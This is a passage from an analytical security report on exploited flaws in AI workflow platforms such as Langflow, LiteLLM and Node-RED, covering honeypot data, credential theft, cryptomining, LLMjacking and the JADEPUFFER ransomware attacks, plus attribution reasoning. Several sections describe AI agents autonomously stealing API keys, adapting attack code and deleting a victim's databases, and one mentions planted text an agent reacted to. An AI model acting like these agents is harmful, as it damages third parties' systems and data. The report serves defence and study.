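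This last account is almost certainly right. Tenable's advisory recommends version 1.9.0 or later, and VulnCheck's *New exploits, queries, and detections for openDCIM, Windmill, Samba, and Langflow* (2026) already listed 1.8.4 as the last vulnerable release on 24 April. The Stack also names 1.9.0 as the fixed version. That release came out about three months after Tenable first contacted the maintainers in January. The Stack's figure of six months probably includes the time the maintainers took to confirm the fix.

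Tenable tried to reach the maintainers three times in January and February before it published the flaw on 27 March. A fix came out less than three weeks later, and VulnCheck still knew of no attacks on 24 April. The first attack in its records was on 20 May, against a decoy that had been online for eight days. VulnCheck added the flaw to its catalog on 8 June. Reports that month that no patch existed were wrong, because one had come out before the first known attack.

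### Twelve exploited Langflow flaws, or thirteen?

VulnCheck's list of 11 August 2026 had twelve exploited Langflow flaws. Before 2026, it knew of only one, CVE-2025-3248. It learned in 2026 that the other eleven had been exploited, though one of those flaws dates from 2024. On 30 October, CISA's catalog still had only six of the twelve, according to The Hacker News.

Reiter and colleagues list when each flaw entered the two catalogs. CISA added CVE-2026-9198 on the same day as VulnCheck, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) warned of active attacks two days later in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026). CVE-2026-33017 reached CISA's catalog six days after VulnCheck's, but CVE-2025-34291 took 118 days and CVE-2026-0770 took 157. A company that patched only the flaws in CISA's catalog could have left a known exploited flaw open for five months.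 It might also have ignored CVE-2026-5027, which an intruder had used to steal credentials from a decoy.

VulnCheck's list is longer than CISA's, but CISA may still have been right to wait. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it benefits from finding them early, and it can add a flaw after seeing a single attack on its own decoys. VulnCheck's catalog is still the more useful warning for anyone running a public Langflow server, because an unnecessary upgrade normally does much less harm than a break-in.

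CVE-2026-0768 brings the total to thirteen flaws. It isn't in VulnCheck's list of twelve, which ends on 11 August, before the first attacks at the end of that month. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) dates those attacks to 29 August, while The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) gives 30 August. Security Affairs mentions only six other Langflow flaws that VulnCheck had listed that year, but VulnCheck's dated list has eleven.

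SecurityWeek lists Langflow releases up to 1.4.2 as affected by CVE-2026-0768, but Holm Security notes that Langflow's makers had not confirmed a fix. Holm advises administrators to upgrade anyway and to restrict access to the server.

CVE-2026-105740, which lets logged-in users run commands, may be a fourteenth. According to a headline on the site where Ferris writes, attackers tried to exploit it 1,423 times between 19 September and mid-October. Ferris also mentions more than 1,400 attacks on a critical flaw, but doesn't say who counted them.

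At least four of the thirteen exploited CVEs concern Langflow's code checker, so they don't represent thirteen separate mistakes. CISA's catalog also includes other AI products. In early September, CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette (the web library LiteLLM uses), according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### Node-RED and the missing password

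*After Supermarket Freezers, Factories Next?* (Knake, 2026) describes CVE-2026-58115, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It affects Siemens' IoT2050 series, small industrial computers on which companies can run Node-RED to collect data from machines. The devices didn't require a login for the Node-RED editor, so anyone who could reach the editor over a network could add a flow that runs commands. Node-RED's code isn't at fault, because it lets users run commands by design.

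Siemens disclosed the flaw on 11 August 2026. It was still preparing fixes for some products on 10 November, according to its *SSA-834709* (2026). Intruder's *CVE-2026-58115* (2026) lists four affected device variants and gives Siemens' Industrial OS 4.3.4.1 as the fixed release.

VulnCheck gave its customers detection rules for the flaw on 27 October, and one of its decoys recorded an attack three days later. The timing may be a coincidence, or VulnCheck may have begun to recognize such attacks only when it had the rules. Paul's forum warning about cryptocurrency miners is titled *September 18*, so intruders had probably been taking over open Node-RED servers before VulnCheck had the rules, although those earlier attacks had no CVE number.

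The attacker on VulnCheck's decoy sent a complete flow that started by itself and downloaded a program. *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the same internet address tried the Node-RED flaw 16 times by 1 November. VulnCheck's wider records include 125 hits from that address against eight flaws in all. VulnCheck concluded that this was mass scanning with no particular victim in mind. The address belonged to Microsoft's network, but attackers often rent or hijack cloud machines, so the address does little to identify them.

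The attacks continued into November. On the 19th, Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, warned that attackers were targeting servers in Japan too, according to 日本時事新聞's *認証なしのNode-REDに不正な処理を登録する攻撃 国内でも標的に JPCERT/CCが注意喚起* (2026).

The CVE number applies only to Siemens devices, but the same attack works on any Node-RED editor that strangers can open without a password. On an ordinary server, the missing password is a misconfiguration, so an administrator who only compares version numbers with a list of known flaws won't find it.

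### What the attack counts measure

Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit CVE-2026-0769, CVE-2025-3248 and CVE-2026-5027 on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys, which are servers it deliberately left vulnerable. One attacker can succeed many times. The intruder who installed a cryptocurrency miner, for example, came back to the same decoy in at least five waves between April and June. VulnCheck doesn't say how many decoys it ran or how many attackers it saw, so its count can't be used to work out how often an average Langflow server is attacked.

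CrowdSec counted 275 internet addresses that sent requests matching CVE-2026-33497 between 19 and 31 August, but it can't confirm that any of these attempts succeeded. It also notes that one operator can use many addresses, which seems likely here because 157 of the 251 addresses it had on file for the flaw belonged to a single Amazon cloud region, in Dublin. The 275 addresses could therefore belong to a handful of operators.

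CrowdSec's network recorded 457 reports of the flaw in twelve days, with a peak of 127 on 28 August and only 17 two days later. CrowdSec suspects that someone was collecting signing keys from Langflow servers to use later. If so, the risk to those servers didn't fall with the number of requests, because stolen keys keep working.

Small groups of attackers can also make many attempts on decoys. VulnCheck recorded about 360 attempts on CVE-2026-0768 within roughly two days, but Holm Security reports that they came from only about 20 addresses. All of them hit decoys in the United Kingdom. A company with decoys only in other countries would have seen none of these attempts and could have mistakenly reported that nobody was exploiting the flaw.

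These figures can't be added together or ranked, because one counts successful attacks on decoys, another counts addresses, and GreyNoise's counts connection attempts. None of them counts victims; for example, attackers using a single address may have broken into hundreds of companies or none.

### Why counts of exposed servers disagree

Companies such as Censys and Shodan connect to addresses across the internet and store the responses. To count Langflow servers, someone searches those responses for a feature typical of Langflow, such as the title of its login page. The count depends on which feature they search for and what they treat as one server. If the shop's workflow server answers at two web addresses and at its IP address, one search might count it once and another three times.

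VulnCheck's search found nearly 2,700 public Langflow servers in April 2026. In June, The Hacker News reported about 7,000, citing Censys. Langflow's use was growing, but the number of public servers is unlikely to have more than doubled in under two months, so the searches probably differed.

In August, Reiter and colleagues wrote that "hundreds" of public Langflow servers were still vulnerable. Some of the thousands of others may also have been vulnerable. VulnCheck doesn't say which flaws it checked for, and IBM announced in October that every release before 1.13.0 has at least one critical flaw. The figure probably covers only servers on which VulnCheck could confirm certain flaws from outside. Many servers don't reveal their version or settings to outside scans, so a scan can miss vulnerable ones.

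The figures for n8n vary even more. Around the time of the Ni8mare disclosure in January 2026, Censys saw about 26,500 n8n hosts, King found 70,000, and Attias, of the security company Cyera, estimated 100,000. These figures date from the same few days, so growth can't explain the differences. By July, Censys's count had more than quadrupled. Some of that increase may be real, but Censys's January count was far below King's, so part of the increase probably comes from a change in what Censys counted.

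None of these n8n figures measures how many servers an attacker could take over, which is what an administrator or journalist usually wants to know. As King argued about Ni8mare, that number also depends on how each server is set up.

A Shodan search for Node-RED returned more than 19,000 results, but almost a third came from a handful of systems. Correcting for this, Knake estimated that several thousand installations were reachable. That estimate is more useful than the search total, though a reachable editor may still have a password. For Flowise, VulnCheck puts the number of public servers at 12,000 to 15,000, but according to SecurityWeek, nobody knows how many run a vulnerable version.

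Scans also miss every server on a company's internal network. They can overcount too, because a scanner may mistake a convincing public decoy for a vulnerable company server. Only a few hundred Langflow servers have been confirmed vulnerable, so even a few dozen decoys would noticeably inflate the count.

### What decoys over-represent and what they miss

The Node-RED attacker, who tried eight flaws in unrelated products, is typical of the intruders that decoys record. Such attackers prefer flaws that need no login and work on default settings. At least one of VulnCheck's decoys suited them because it ran an old version of Langflow with automatic login turned on. A decoy also has no administrator to notice a miner and shut the server down, so an intruder can return for weeks and add to the count each time.

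This makes comparisons between products unreliable. Attackers need an account to exploit most of n8n's flaws, and a decoy has no real users who might misuse their access or whose passwords could be stolen elsewhere. Decoy data would probably make n8n look safer than Langflow even if attackers broke into just as many real n8n servers.

Decoys can also miss attacks that need a victim's help. CVE-2025-34291, for example, works only if a logged-in Langflow user opens a malicious page, so a decoy can't record a successful attack unless researchers imitate that user. The Hacker News reports that MuddyWater, a hacking group backed by the Iranian state, has used this flaw. A group that chooses its victims has little reason to attack an unknown server with no company behind it, so decoys are especially unlikely to catch the attackers who may do the most damage.

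Records from real companies' servers would fill some of these gaps, as Microsoft's did for the LiteLLM intrusion. But a security company can search only the systems it monitors, and those may not include a Langflow server that someone set up for a demonstration and then forgot.

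## What do intruders do once they are inside?

Most of the intruders researchers have described in detail searched for credentials, installed a cryptocurrency miner, or did both. Others used stolen keys to run language models at the owner's expense or used the server to attack other machines, and at least one attacker demanded ransoms.

Many of these accounts are of attacks on decoys, but Microsoft describes three break-ins it investigated, apparently on customers' systems. In the ransom attacks, the operator probably started from a decoy and then damaged a real company's database.

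### Stealing credentials

On 12 May 2026, VulnCheck put a decoy server online running Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login turned on. On 20 May, an intruder exploited the file-upload flaw CVE-2026-5027 and got a shell, which let them type commands directly to the server. Over the next nine days, the intruder installed a Python program that collects credentials, software for relaying traffic, and SimpleHelp, a remote-support product that also works well for controlling a compromised server. On 29 May, the intruder set a script to run every hour, a common way to keep access after losing a connection.

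The credential collector ran for about 20 seconds on 30 May and sent what it found to an outside server. The decoy still had an open connection to a command server when VulnCheck examined it on 8 June, according to Reiter and colleagues. An administrator who noticed the first tools might have had more than a week to respond before the collector ran, but the intruder had a shell from the first day and could have read some keys by hand.

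A standard collector checks where ordinary servers keep secrets, such as cloud configuration files and SSH keys, which people use to log in remotely. The intruders on Wiz's decoys also checked the folders where LiteLLM, an AI gateway, keeps its settings, and they queried its Python code for the master key by name. Wiz concludes that these attackers, or whoever wrote their tools, knew LiteLLM's internals.

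That is a fair conclusion about what the attackers knew, but the query may not have given them a key. Wiz says they took the key from the running gateway's memory. However, the command Wiz published starts a new Python process, which loads its own copy of LiteLLM and can't read the gateway's memory. Wiz doesn't show what the command returned.

Gund and Maniath (Microsoft, 2026) describe a more reliable method. The intruder in their LiteLLM case took the database login from the gateway's environment variables and also searched those variables for the model providers' keys and the master key. A program sent the results to an outside server and had two backup ways of sending them. The database ran as a separate service in Microsoft's cloud, so the intruder extended the theft beyond the gateway by using the stolen login.

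Microsoft thinks this intruder probably got in through LiteLLM's connection test, combined with the BadHost flaw that let strangers bypass the login.

In Microsoft's second case, the intruder targeted RAGFlow, a platform for answering questions from a company's documents. The intruder added code to the part of RAGFlow that saves model providers' keys, so they got a copy of each new key that someone entered. The code loaded again each time RAGFlow started, and it hid its own errors so that nobody would notice if the copying failed.

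The server has to be clean before an administrator follows the usual advice to replace every key after a break-in. Any new keys entered in the infected RAGFlow would have gone to the attackers too.

The Kestra intruder reached credentials belonging to other programs on the same machine. Companies often use Docker to run several programs on one machine, each in its own container. Docker accepts commands through a channel called the Docker socket, which the Kestra container could access. The intruder used the socket to read the other containers' environment variables. If the shop ran its accounting software in a container beside a workflow platform set up this way, an intruder could read the accounting password even if no flow had ever used it.

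### Mining cryptocurrency

A miner earns money from any server with a processor, so it suits attackers who don't know or care whose machine they've broken into. In VulnCheck's other decoy case, such an operation developed slowly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened on the decoy |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Intruder got in through CVE-2025-3248 and left a marker file |
| 19 May | Intruder installed software for relaying traffic |
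| 25 May | Intruder set up a tunnel for sending traffic through the server |
| 29 May | Mining started |
| 10 June | Intruder turned off the system's audit log |
| 23 June | Intruder used CVE-2026-0769 to install a hidden program, a spare copy and a watchdog script |
| 24 June | Intruder ran a tool for trying known exploits, apparently to find other targets |
| 25 June | Intruder opened a live session and connected from the decoy to another machine |

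Mining started 37 days after the first break-in. One plausible explanation is that an automated scanner marked the server in April and somebody came back later. Reiter and colleagues attribute all the activity to one attacker, but they don't explain how they ruled out several. A server with such a well-known flaw can easily have more than one intruder. It is also a little odd that someone who already had access needed a second flaw in June, though they may have lost access in between. The audit log was off, so VulnCheck has little record of those two weeks.

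Intruders sometimes find each other on the same server. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the attacker searched for other people's miners, deleted the scheduled tasks that restarted them, and adjusted the processor to mine faster.

The attacker also took steps to keep access to the server. Microsoft found a new SSH key on one of the server's accounts, which would have let the attacker log in again without using any flaw in LiteLLM. Some of the malicious programs had names resembling ordinary Linux services, and the attacker had protected files against deletion. An administrator who removed the miner and upgraded LiteLLM could easily have left the SSH key in place.

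Wiz found a miner on a Langflow decoy, in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder. An administrator might expect to see that folder on a server full of AI tools. After the attacks on LiteLLM's connection test, a miner kept running in memory while the attacker's program deleted its files from disk.

A server can also hold something much more valuable to steal than processor time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 12 June the British security company Darktrace saw a LiteLLM gateway, apparently a customer's, mining cryptocurrency. The gateway ran in Amazon's cloud and had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models.

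The next day, Darktrace saw suspicious use of credentials and apparent attempts to reach AI services. It could not confirm that this was connected to the miner, according to SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack*. The miner's owner may have taken the credentials, or another attacker may have had them already. The miner's owner may also never have noticed the access to Bedrock, since mining software works the same on any server.

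### Using stolen access to language models

Model providers charge by use, so an attacker with a stolen key can run up the owner's bill. Security companies call this LLMjacking. On decoys that accepted LiteLLM's default master key, Wiz saw attackers ask the model behind the gateway which model it was. The answer helps them decide whether to steal the key, use the gateway as it is, or move on.

Thieves can test a stolen credential almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes planting fake Amazon cloud credentials on a small network of decoys. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets. Within ten seconds, someone tried them on the cheapest text-generating model in Amazon Bedrock, probably to see whether they worked. Machines in Google's cloud took 53 sets over six days, all apparently running the same script. These were ordinary web decoys, so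 they don't measure how often workflow platforms lose credentials, but they show how little time an owner has to revoke one.

In October 2026, an attacker collected credentials in bulk by putting malware into a release of LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the release was available for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads, some of which may have been automated. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which of Amazon's models the stolen accounts could use.

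The attacker entered LiteLLM's systems with a key that its developers had accidentally published in May. The developers noticed at the time and removed the file containing it, but never revoked the key. Users who installed the malicious release had done nothing wrong, and keeping their gateway off the internet would not have kept the malware out.

Some criminals now use stolen model access to run AI agents that look for more access to steal. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, says the company ran decoys that looked like language model servers from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Criminals' agents used the decoys as if they were real models, so they sent Amazon their working memory along with their requests. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security with AI agents.

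Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), a blog's summary of Amazon's findings, describes a campaign in which AI agents searched the internet for servers running LiteLLM, Langflow, Dify and similar software. The agents stole API keys for model providers, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The gateway that the agents ran on drew from this pool, so the stolen keys could help power later thefts.

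The agents graded each find as 1 for an untested lead, 2 for a working key, or 3 for a measurable payoff, such as a balance they could spend. Their methods were mostly old, such as trying LiteLLM's default master key or trying to exploit CVE-2025-3248.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers hijacked Zenity's decoys too, and used them to run attack agents against other organizations. Zenity compares this to cryptomining, except that the attackers steal model access instead of processor time. The comparison holds for the owner's costs, but a hijacked model can do far more harm to other people than a cryptominer can.

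### Recruiting servers into botnets

In an early attack on Langflow, intruders added servers to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that one operator controls together. The security company Trend Micro reported the attack in June 2025, about two months after the disclosure of CVE-2025-3248, the flaw the attackers used. The attackers collected basic information about each server, then ran a script that downloaded and installed the botnet's program, Flodrix. Flodrix receives commands from a central server and can make infected machines flood a target with traffic until it stops responding.

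For that purpose, a Langflow server is about as useful as any other machine with a good connection. By 2026, attackers on Wiz's decoys were looking for keys that exist only in AI software. This looks like a real change in what attackers want, though Trend Micro and Wiz studied different attackers using different methods.

Both intruders that VulnCheck watched also installed software that relays traffic through the server, which can make attacks on others seem to come from the victim's address instead of the attacker's. If someone did this to the shop's server, the first sign of trouble might be a complaint from someone attacked through it.

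### Extortion through a Langflow server

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that began on a Langflow server and ended with a ransom note in a database on another machine. Sysdig, the cloud security company where Clark works, published the account on 1 July and named the operator JADEPUFFER.

The operator entered Langflow through CVE-2025-3248 and first searched for keys to model providers, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. The operator then sent programs through Langflow to copy its database and look for other services on the internal network. One of these was a file store that still accepted its default password, and the operator took a file of credentials from it. The operator also set the Langflow server to contact a command server every 30 minutes.

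The main target was a separate server on the public internet. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, software from Alibaba that stores settings for a company's other programs. The operator's programs connected to this target from the Langflow server, logged in to the database as its chief administrator, and created a new administrator account in Nacos.

They then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and their version history, and left a ransom note in a new table. After that, they began deleting whole databases. According to a comment in the code, the operator had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

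Paying would probably not have helped the victim, because the program printed its random encryption key once and didn't save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the encrypted settings were lost for good. That may be slightly too strong, because the operator could evidently read what other programs in this attack printed. The key might therefore survive in the operator's records, though no victim could count on that.

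### ENCFORGE

The operator returned to the same Langflow server after Sysdig's first report came out, this time with a purpose-built encryption program called ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 20 July 2026) attributes the two attacks to one operator, mainly because both ransom notes give the same email address.

The operator searched for credentials again, then discovered that the Langflow container could use the Docker socket, which is enough to take over the whole host machine. The operator tried to download ENCFORGE into the container, but the download failed. The operator then used a series of scripts meant to break out of the container and run ENCFORGE on the host. Clark's timeline lists seven versions in about five and a half minutes, each a modification of the last.

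Clark describes the last version as a working escape, but the article doesn't show that ENCFORGE encrypted any files. The script was supposed to copy the program out of the container, but the download into the container had failed, so there may have been nothing to copy. What we know about ENCFORGE comes from studying a copy that Sysdig's researchers fetched from the attacker's server, and nobody has described any damage to a victim.

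ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types. Clark names 22 that people use for AI, including trained models, training data and the indexes that AI systems use to search documents. The list also includes Apple's word-processing files. Clark calls the program "built specifically" for AI infrastructure. The list alone would also fit a general program whose author had added AI formats. The program's built-in help is better evidence for Clark's view, because its example of extra files to encrypt is a pair of AI model formats.

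ENCFORGE also handles its encryption key more competently than the first attack did. It encrypts that key with a public key, so only someone with the matching private key can recover it. The operator could therefore sell a victim a working decryption key. ENCFORGE has no network functions, so the operator couldn't use it to copy files elsewhere and threaten to leak them.

Clark estimates that replacing one production model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and engineers' time, and warns that companies often can't restore encrypted models from backups. But a trained model is a set of files, so a company with a copy can restore it. The full estimate applies only to companies with no copy, and part of it to those whose last copy is old. Some companies may well not have backed up their models, since models are large and companies can usually retrain them.

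### Which servers belonged to real victims?

The Langflow server was almost certainly a decoy, although Clark never says so outright. The first article mentions a stolen file saved "inside the jail", meaning an isolated environment, and "planted" text that the attacker responded to. The second attack is stronger evidence, because a real company would be very unlikely to leave the server in the state it was in. Sysdig had just published a report about the server, yet it was still running a version of Langflow with a flaw from early 2025, and Sysdig was still recording.

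If the server was a decoy, the credentials on it may have been fake too, along with the file store and its default password. In that case, the second attack probably had no victim.

Clark calls the database server a victim's production server and removes names from the published code. However, Sysdig saw only what passed through the Langflow server during this part of the attack. The figure of 1,342 comes from the attacker's ransom note, and Clark doesn't report any contact with the database's owner. A real company probably lost data, but the only evidence of how much is the attacker's claim.

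It also means that an attacker probably used Sysdig's decoy to damage somebody else's database. Anyone who runs a realistic decoy takes this risk unless they restrict its outgoing connections. Restricting them makes the decoy less convincing.

### Did an AI agent run the attack?

Clark calls the first attack the earliest documented case of "agentic ransomware", meaning that a language model ran the whole extortion. Clark is claiming that the model wrote the code, chose each step based on the results of the last one, and acted without human intervention.

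The code contained many plain-English comments, such as explanations of why certain databases were worth deleting first. People rarely comment short, single-use programs, but language models routinely do. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, though a person could have asked a chatbot for each program and sent it by hand. Microsoft noticed similar traits in programs from its own cases, including careful error handling and explanatory comments, but drew no conclusion about who or what had written them.

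Clark's best evidence that the model also chose the steps is a repair that took 31 seconds. The operator's program had created an administrator account in Nacos, but the first login failed. Clark thinks the program had stored a blank password because it couldn't run a helper program correctly. Twelve seconds after the failed login, the operator tried a default account and prepared a simpler password. Nineteen seconds later, a new program deleted the broken account, created the password a different way and stored it properly, and the next login worked.

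A person working alone could hardly have read the error, found the cause and written the new program in that time. An agent that reads error messages is also a much simpler explanation than a fixed script. A script might have included a second method in case the first failed, but it would also have had to anticipate quite different problems in the same attack. When the file store replied in an unexpected format, the next program could read that format. When links between databases prevented a deletion, the next program switched off the check that was blocking it.

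Clark also counts more than 600 distinct programs, or payloads, in a "compressed window" of time, but doesn't give its length, so we can't calculate a rate. The variety of payloads matters more than the number, since an ordinary scanning tool can send thousands of nearly identical requests.

According to Clark, the attacker responded to the planted text with an action that made sense only if it had read and understood the text, and this happened again in sessions weeks apart. That rules out a simple scanner, but not a person. Clark doesn't reveal the text or the action, perhaps to keep the trick useful. The response is strong evidence of a language model if the text was an instruction that only a language model would follow, but much weaker evidence if it was a note about where to find a password.

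Clark can't tell whether the operator controls the Bitcoin address in the first ransom note. The address appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, and its owner moves every payment on at once. If a model made up the payment details and discarded the encryption key, the attack destroyed a company's data with no way for anyone to profit.

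The combined evidence makes it very likely that an AI agent wrote the programs and decided most of the steps. The third claim, that no person intervened, is much harder to support with evidence from the Langflow server, because someone could have watched the whole attack, approved the deletion of the databases or typed a new instruction halfway through without leaving a trace there.

A person may also have supplied important parts of the attack before it began. Clark never saw the agent find the database's administrator password and says its origin is unknown. If the operator gave the agent that password and the server's address, the agent didn't discover its main target, and the Langflow break-in mainly gave it a place to attack from. Somebody also had to set up the command server and give the agent its goal. ENCFORGE arrived as a finished program, and someone must hold its private key if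 the operator plans to sell decryption.

Clark's claim that this was a first depends on no person having directed the agent, which is the part with the weakest evidence. Anthropic had earlier described a criminal who used Claude Code to break into networks and extort money over stolen data, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations in a month. In that case, by Anthropic's account, a person directed the agent.

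It is no longer surprising that an agent could do this work. The first JADEPUFFER attack relied on old flaws and default settings, while the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. Other companies have reported criminals using agents. In late October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described "machine-speed intrusions" with ARTEX and similar frameworks. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported explosive growth in successful attacks of this kind during the first three weeks of November.

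Some of these later investigations had evidence that Sysdig lacked. Clark had no access to JADEPUFFER's instructions or settings, but Amazon's decoys received the instructions criminals had given their agents. McCarthy and Ramati obtained one operator's leaked logs, so they could follow an attack from both sides. Records like these can show what a person told the agent to do and when that person stepped in.

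## How do investigators link separate attacks to one operator?

Investigators usually have only the traces an attack leaves on a server, such as the IP address it came from, the programs the intruder installed, or the email address in a ransom note. They seldom get the operator's logs or an agent's instructions. To link two attacks, they look for traces that match and ask how likely each match would be if two unrelated operators were responsible.

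An indicator found in two attacks is weak evidence of a single operator when many attackers share it. Recorded Future's *Langflow: CVE-2025-3248* reports that GreyNoise saw 361 internet addresses trying to exploit this Langflow flaw, so two break-ins through it could easily have different operators. A match also means less if other people can copy the indicator. A mismatch is usually weak evidence of different operators, because one operator can rent a new server in minutes.

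Some indicators are more common than they look. On the command server from JADEPUFFER's second attack, Clark found a copy of Python in which one program's name began with the Greek letter pi. Python 3.14, the version on that server, adds a program with this name to the virtual environments (separate Python setups for individual projects) it creates on Linux, as a joke about the version number. Clark took the name for a disguise, since a search for "python" would miss it. An investigator who treated it as JADEPUFFER's signature could wrongly link ordinary Python users to the attacks.

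Investigators can link attacks to one operator without knowing who the operator is. Microsoft gives provisional names beginning with "Storm" to groups it hasn't fully identified. One of them, Storm-3358, began attacking financial companies in October 2026, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

### Strong and weak indicators

The table ranks six kinds of indicator, roughly from strongest to weakest.

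| Indicator | Who else might share it? | Can the operator change it? | Can an imitator copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded encryption key | Almost nobody, unless one developer supplies several criminals | Yes, by generating a new pair of keys | Yes, but the imitator couldn't decrypt the victim's files |
| Payment or email contact | Few people, if the contact is real | Yes, but earlier victims may lose touch | Easily, but payments or replies go to the owner |
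| Command server | Other customers of the same criminal service | Yes, by renting another | Yes, but its owner would control the imitator's victims |
| File fingerprint | Everyone who uses the same file | Yes, by changing a single byte | Yes, by getting the file |
| Source address | Other users of the same proxy, and earlier or later renters | Yes, within minutes | Only by using the same machine or network |
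| Working habits | Everyone with the same tools, training or AI model | With some effort | Often |

Which evidence is stronger depends on the case. For example, the fingerprint of a program that only one group has used is better evidence than an email address that security companies have widely published.

A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. ENCFORGE, the encryption program from JADEPUFFER's second attack, has one fingerprint for the file the operator compressed and another for the unpacked version. Common threat databases recognized neither. Clark's detection rule therefore searches the unpacked program for the names of its source code folders, which survive when someone recompiles it. A match would show that two attacks used the same code, but the attackers might be separate customers of one developer.

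The rule can also search for ENCFORGE's embedded public key, which is better evidence of a single operator because only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the files. The key can't link the two known JADEPUFFER attacks, since the first used no public key, but it could link a third attack to the second. A different key in a third attack would be weak evidence of a different operator, because ENCFORGE's ransom note claims that each victim has a unique key and the program mentions a companion tool for generating keys.

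### Did one operator carry out both JADEPUFFER attacks?

Both ransom notes contain the same email address, which Clark calls "the strongest attribution link". Both attacks also hit the same Langflow server and, according to Clark's lists of indicators, came from the same source address, though the later attack used a new command server.

When Clark first investigated the email address, it was an excellent indicator of a shared operator. Clark found no earlier trace of it in threat databases, victims' forums or abuse reports. It is a Proton Mail address with a letter and eight digits before the @ sign. That format allows about 2.6 billion combinations, so two operators were very unlikely to choose the same one by chance.

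But Sysdig published the contact in full, along with the source address, on 1 July 2026, before the second attack, so anyone who had read the article could have put the contact into their own program. Clark wrote in the second article that the operator returned "Following the publication of our initial research on July 3, 2026". The date could refer to the publication or the return, but either way the attack came after the first article. Clark's detection rule for ENCFORGE is dated 15 July, so the attack probably happened in the first half of July.

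ENCFORGE's build date might still be evidence against an imitator. If someone compiled it with that contact before 1 July, they didn't get the contact from Sysdig's article. But Clark doesn't give a build date, and no threat database had an earlier copy that could help establish one.

An imitator would also have had trouble making money, because a victim who wanted to pay would have written to the first operator's mailbox and the imitator would never have seen the message. That wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to destroy files or mislead investigators, but ENCFORGE looks designed to collect ransoms. It preserves a way to decrypt the files and can resume after an interruption without damaging those it has already encrypted, features that would be of little use to someone who only wanted to destroy them.

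This argument assumes that the first operator controlled the mailbox. Clark wondered whether a language model had invented the contact address, as it may have done with the Bitcoin address in the same note. If so, the mailbox may not have existed on 1 July, and a reader of Sysdig's article could have registered it and collected the ransoms. Nothing suggests that this happened, and it would be a needlessly indirect way to get an email address.

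The source address is harder to copy than the contact. An attacker can put a false source address on a packet, but the replies go to the machine that actually has that address. To exploit Langflow and read the results, the attacker has to control that machine or send traffic through it. During the first attack, the operator also set the Langflow server to contact the machine at the source address every 30 minutes. This suggests the operator controlled the machine, since a proxy that many criminals share would be a strange place to receive those check-ins.

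The address could have passed to a new user, because hosting companies rent the same machine to successive customers and criminals sometimes break into each other's servers. But the new user would also have had to copy JADEPUFFER's contact from Sysdig's article, then attack the same Langflow server within about two weeks. Sysdig hadn't published that server's address, although anyone scanning for old Langflow versions could have found it.

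Clark's conclusion is therefore probably right, but the email address alone doesn't justify it. An imitator could have copied the email address from the article, and a new renter could have ended up with the source IP address by accident. One person is much less likely to have done both. Clark weakens the case by giving the source IP address only in the list of indicators, without saying which requests in the second attack came from it. The hosting company's customer records could probably settle the question.

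### How publication changes the odds

A small calculation shows how much less useful an indicator can become for linking attacks once someone publishes it. All the numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often criminals reuse their own contact details or copy other people's.

Suppose an investigator initially sees a 10% chance that one operator carried out two attacks, or odds of 1 to 9. The investigator then discovers that both ransom notes give the same contact. The new odds are:

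old odds × (chance of this match with one operator ÷ chance of this match with different operators)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 50, the match is 50 times likelier under one operator.

| | Contact unpublished | Contact published |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match with one operator | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a match with different operators | 1% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 50 | 5 |
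| New odds | 50 to 9 | 5 to 9 |
| Probability of one operator | About 85% | About 36% |

Publishing a contact makes attacks by different operators more likely to share it, while the original operator is no less likely to reuse it. That increase is enough to turn a fairly confident attribution into a doubtful one.

Suppose the second note also repeats the wording of the first, which Sysdig's article had printed too. Someone who copied the contact from the article would probably have copied the wording as well. Once the investigator has counted the contact, the wording therefore adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near 36%. If the wording on its own also has a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying the two ratios would give 25 and wrongly raise the probability to about 74%.

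Investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one measures what an indicator adds to those already counted. The source address adds more than the wording would, because a reader of the article couldn't simply copy the address. If the address had a ratio of 20 after the investigator allowed for the published contact, the combined ratio would be 100 and the probability about 92%.

Investigators can easily make the same mistake with malware. If a third attacker used the identical ENCFORGE file, its fingerprint, public key, contact and ransom note would all match. An investigator could count these as four separate matches, even though the attacker might have got them all by obtaining one file.

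### An address from an ARTEX campaign

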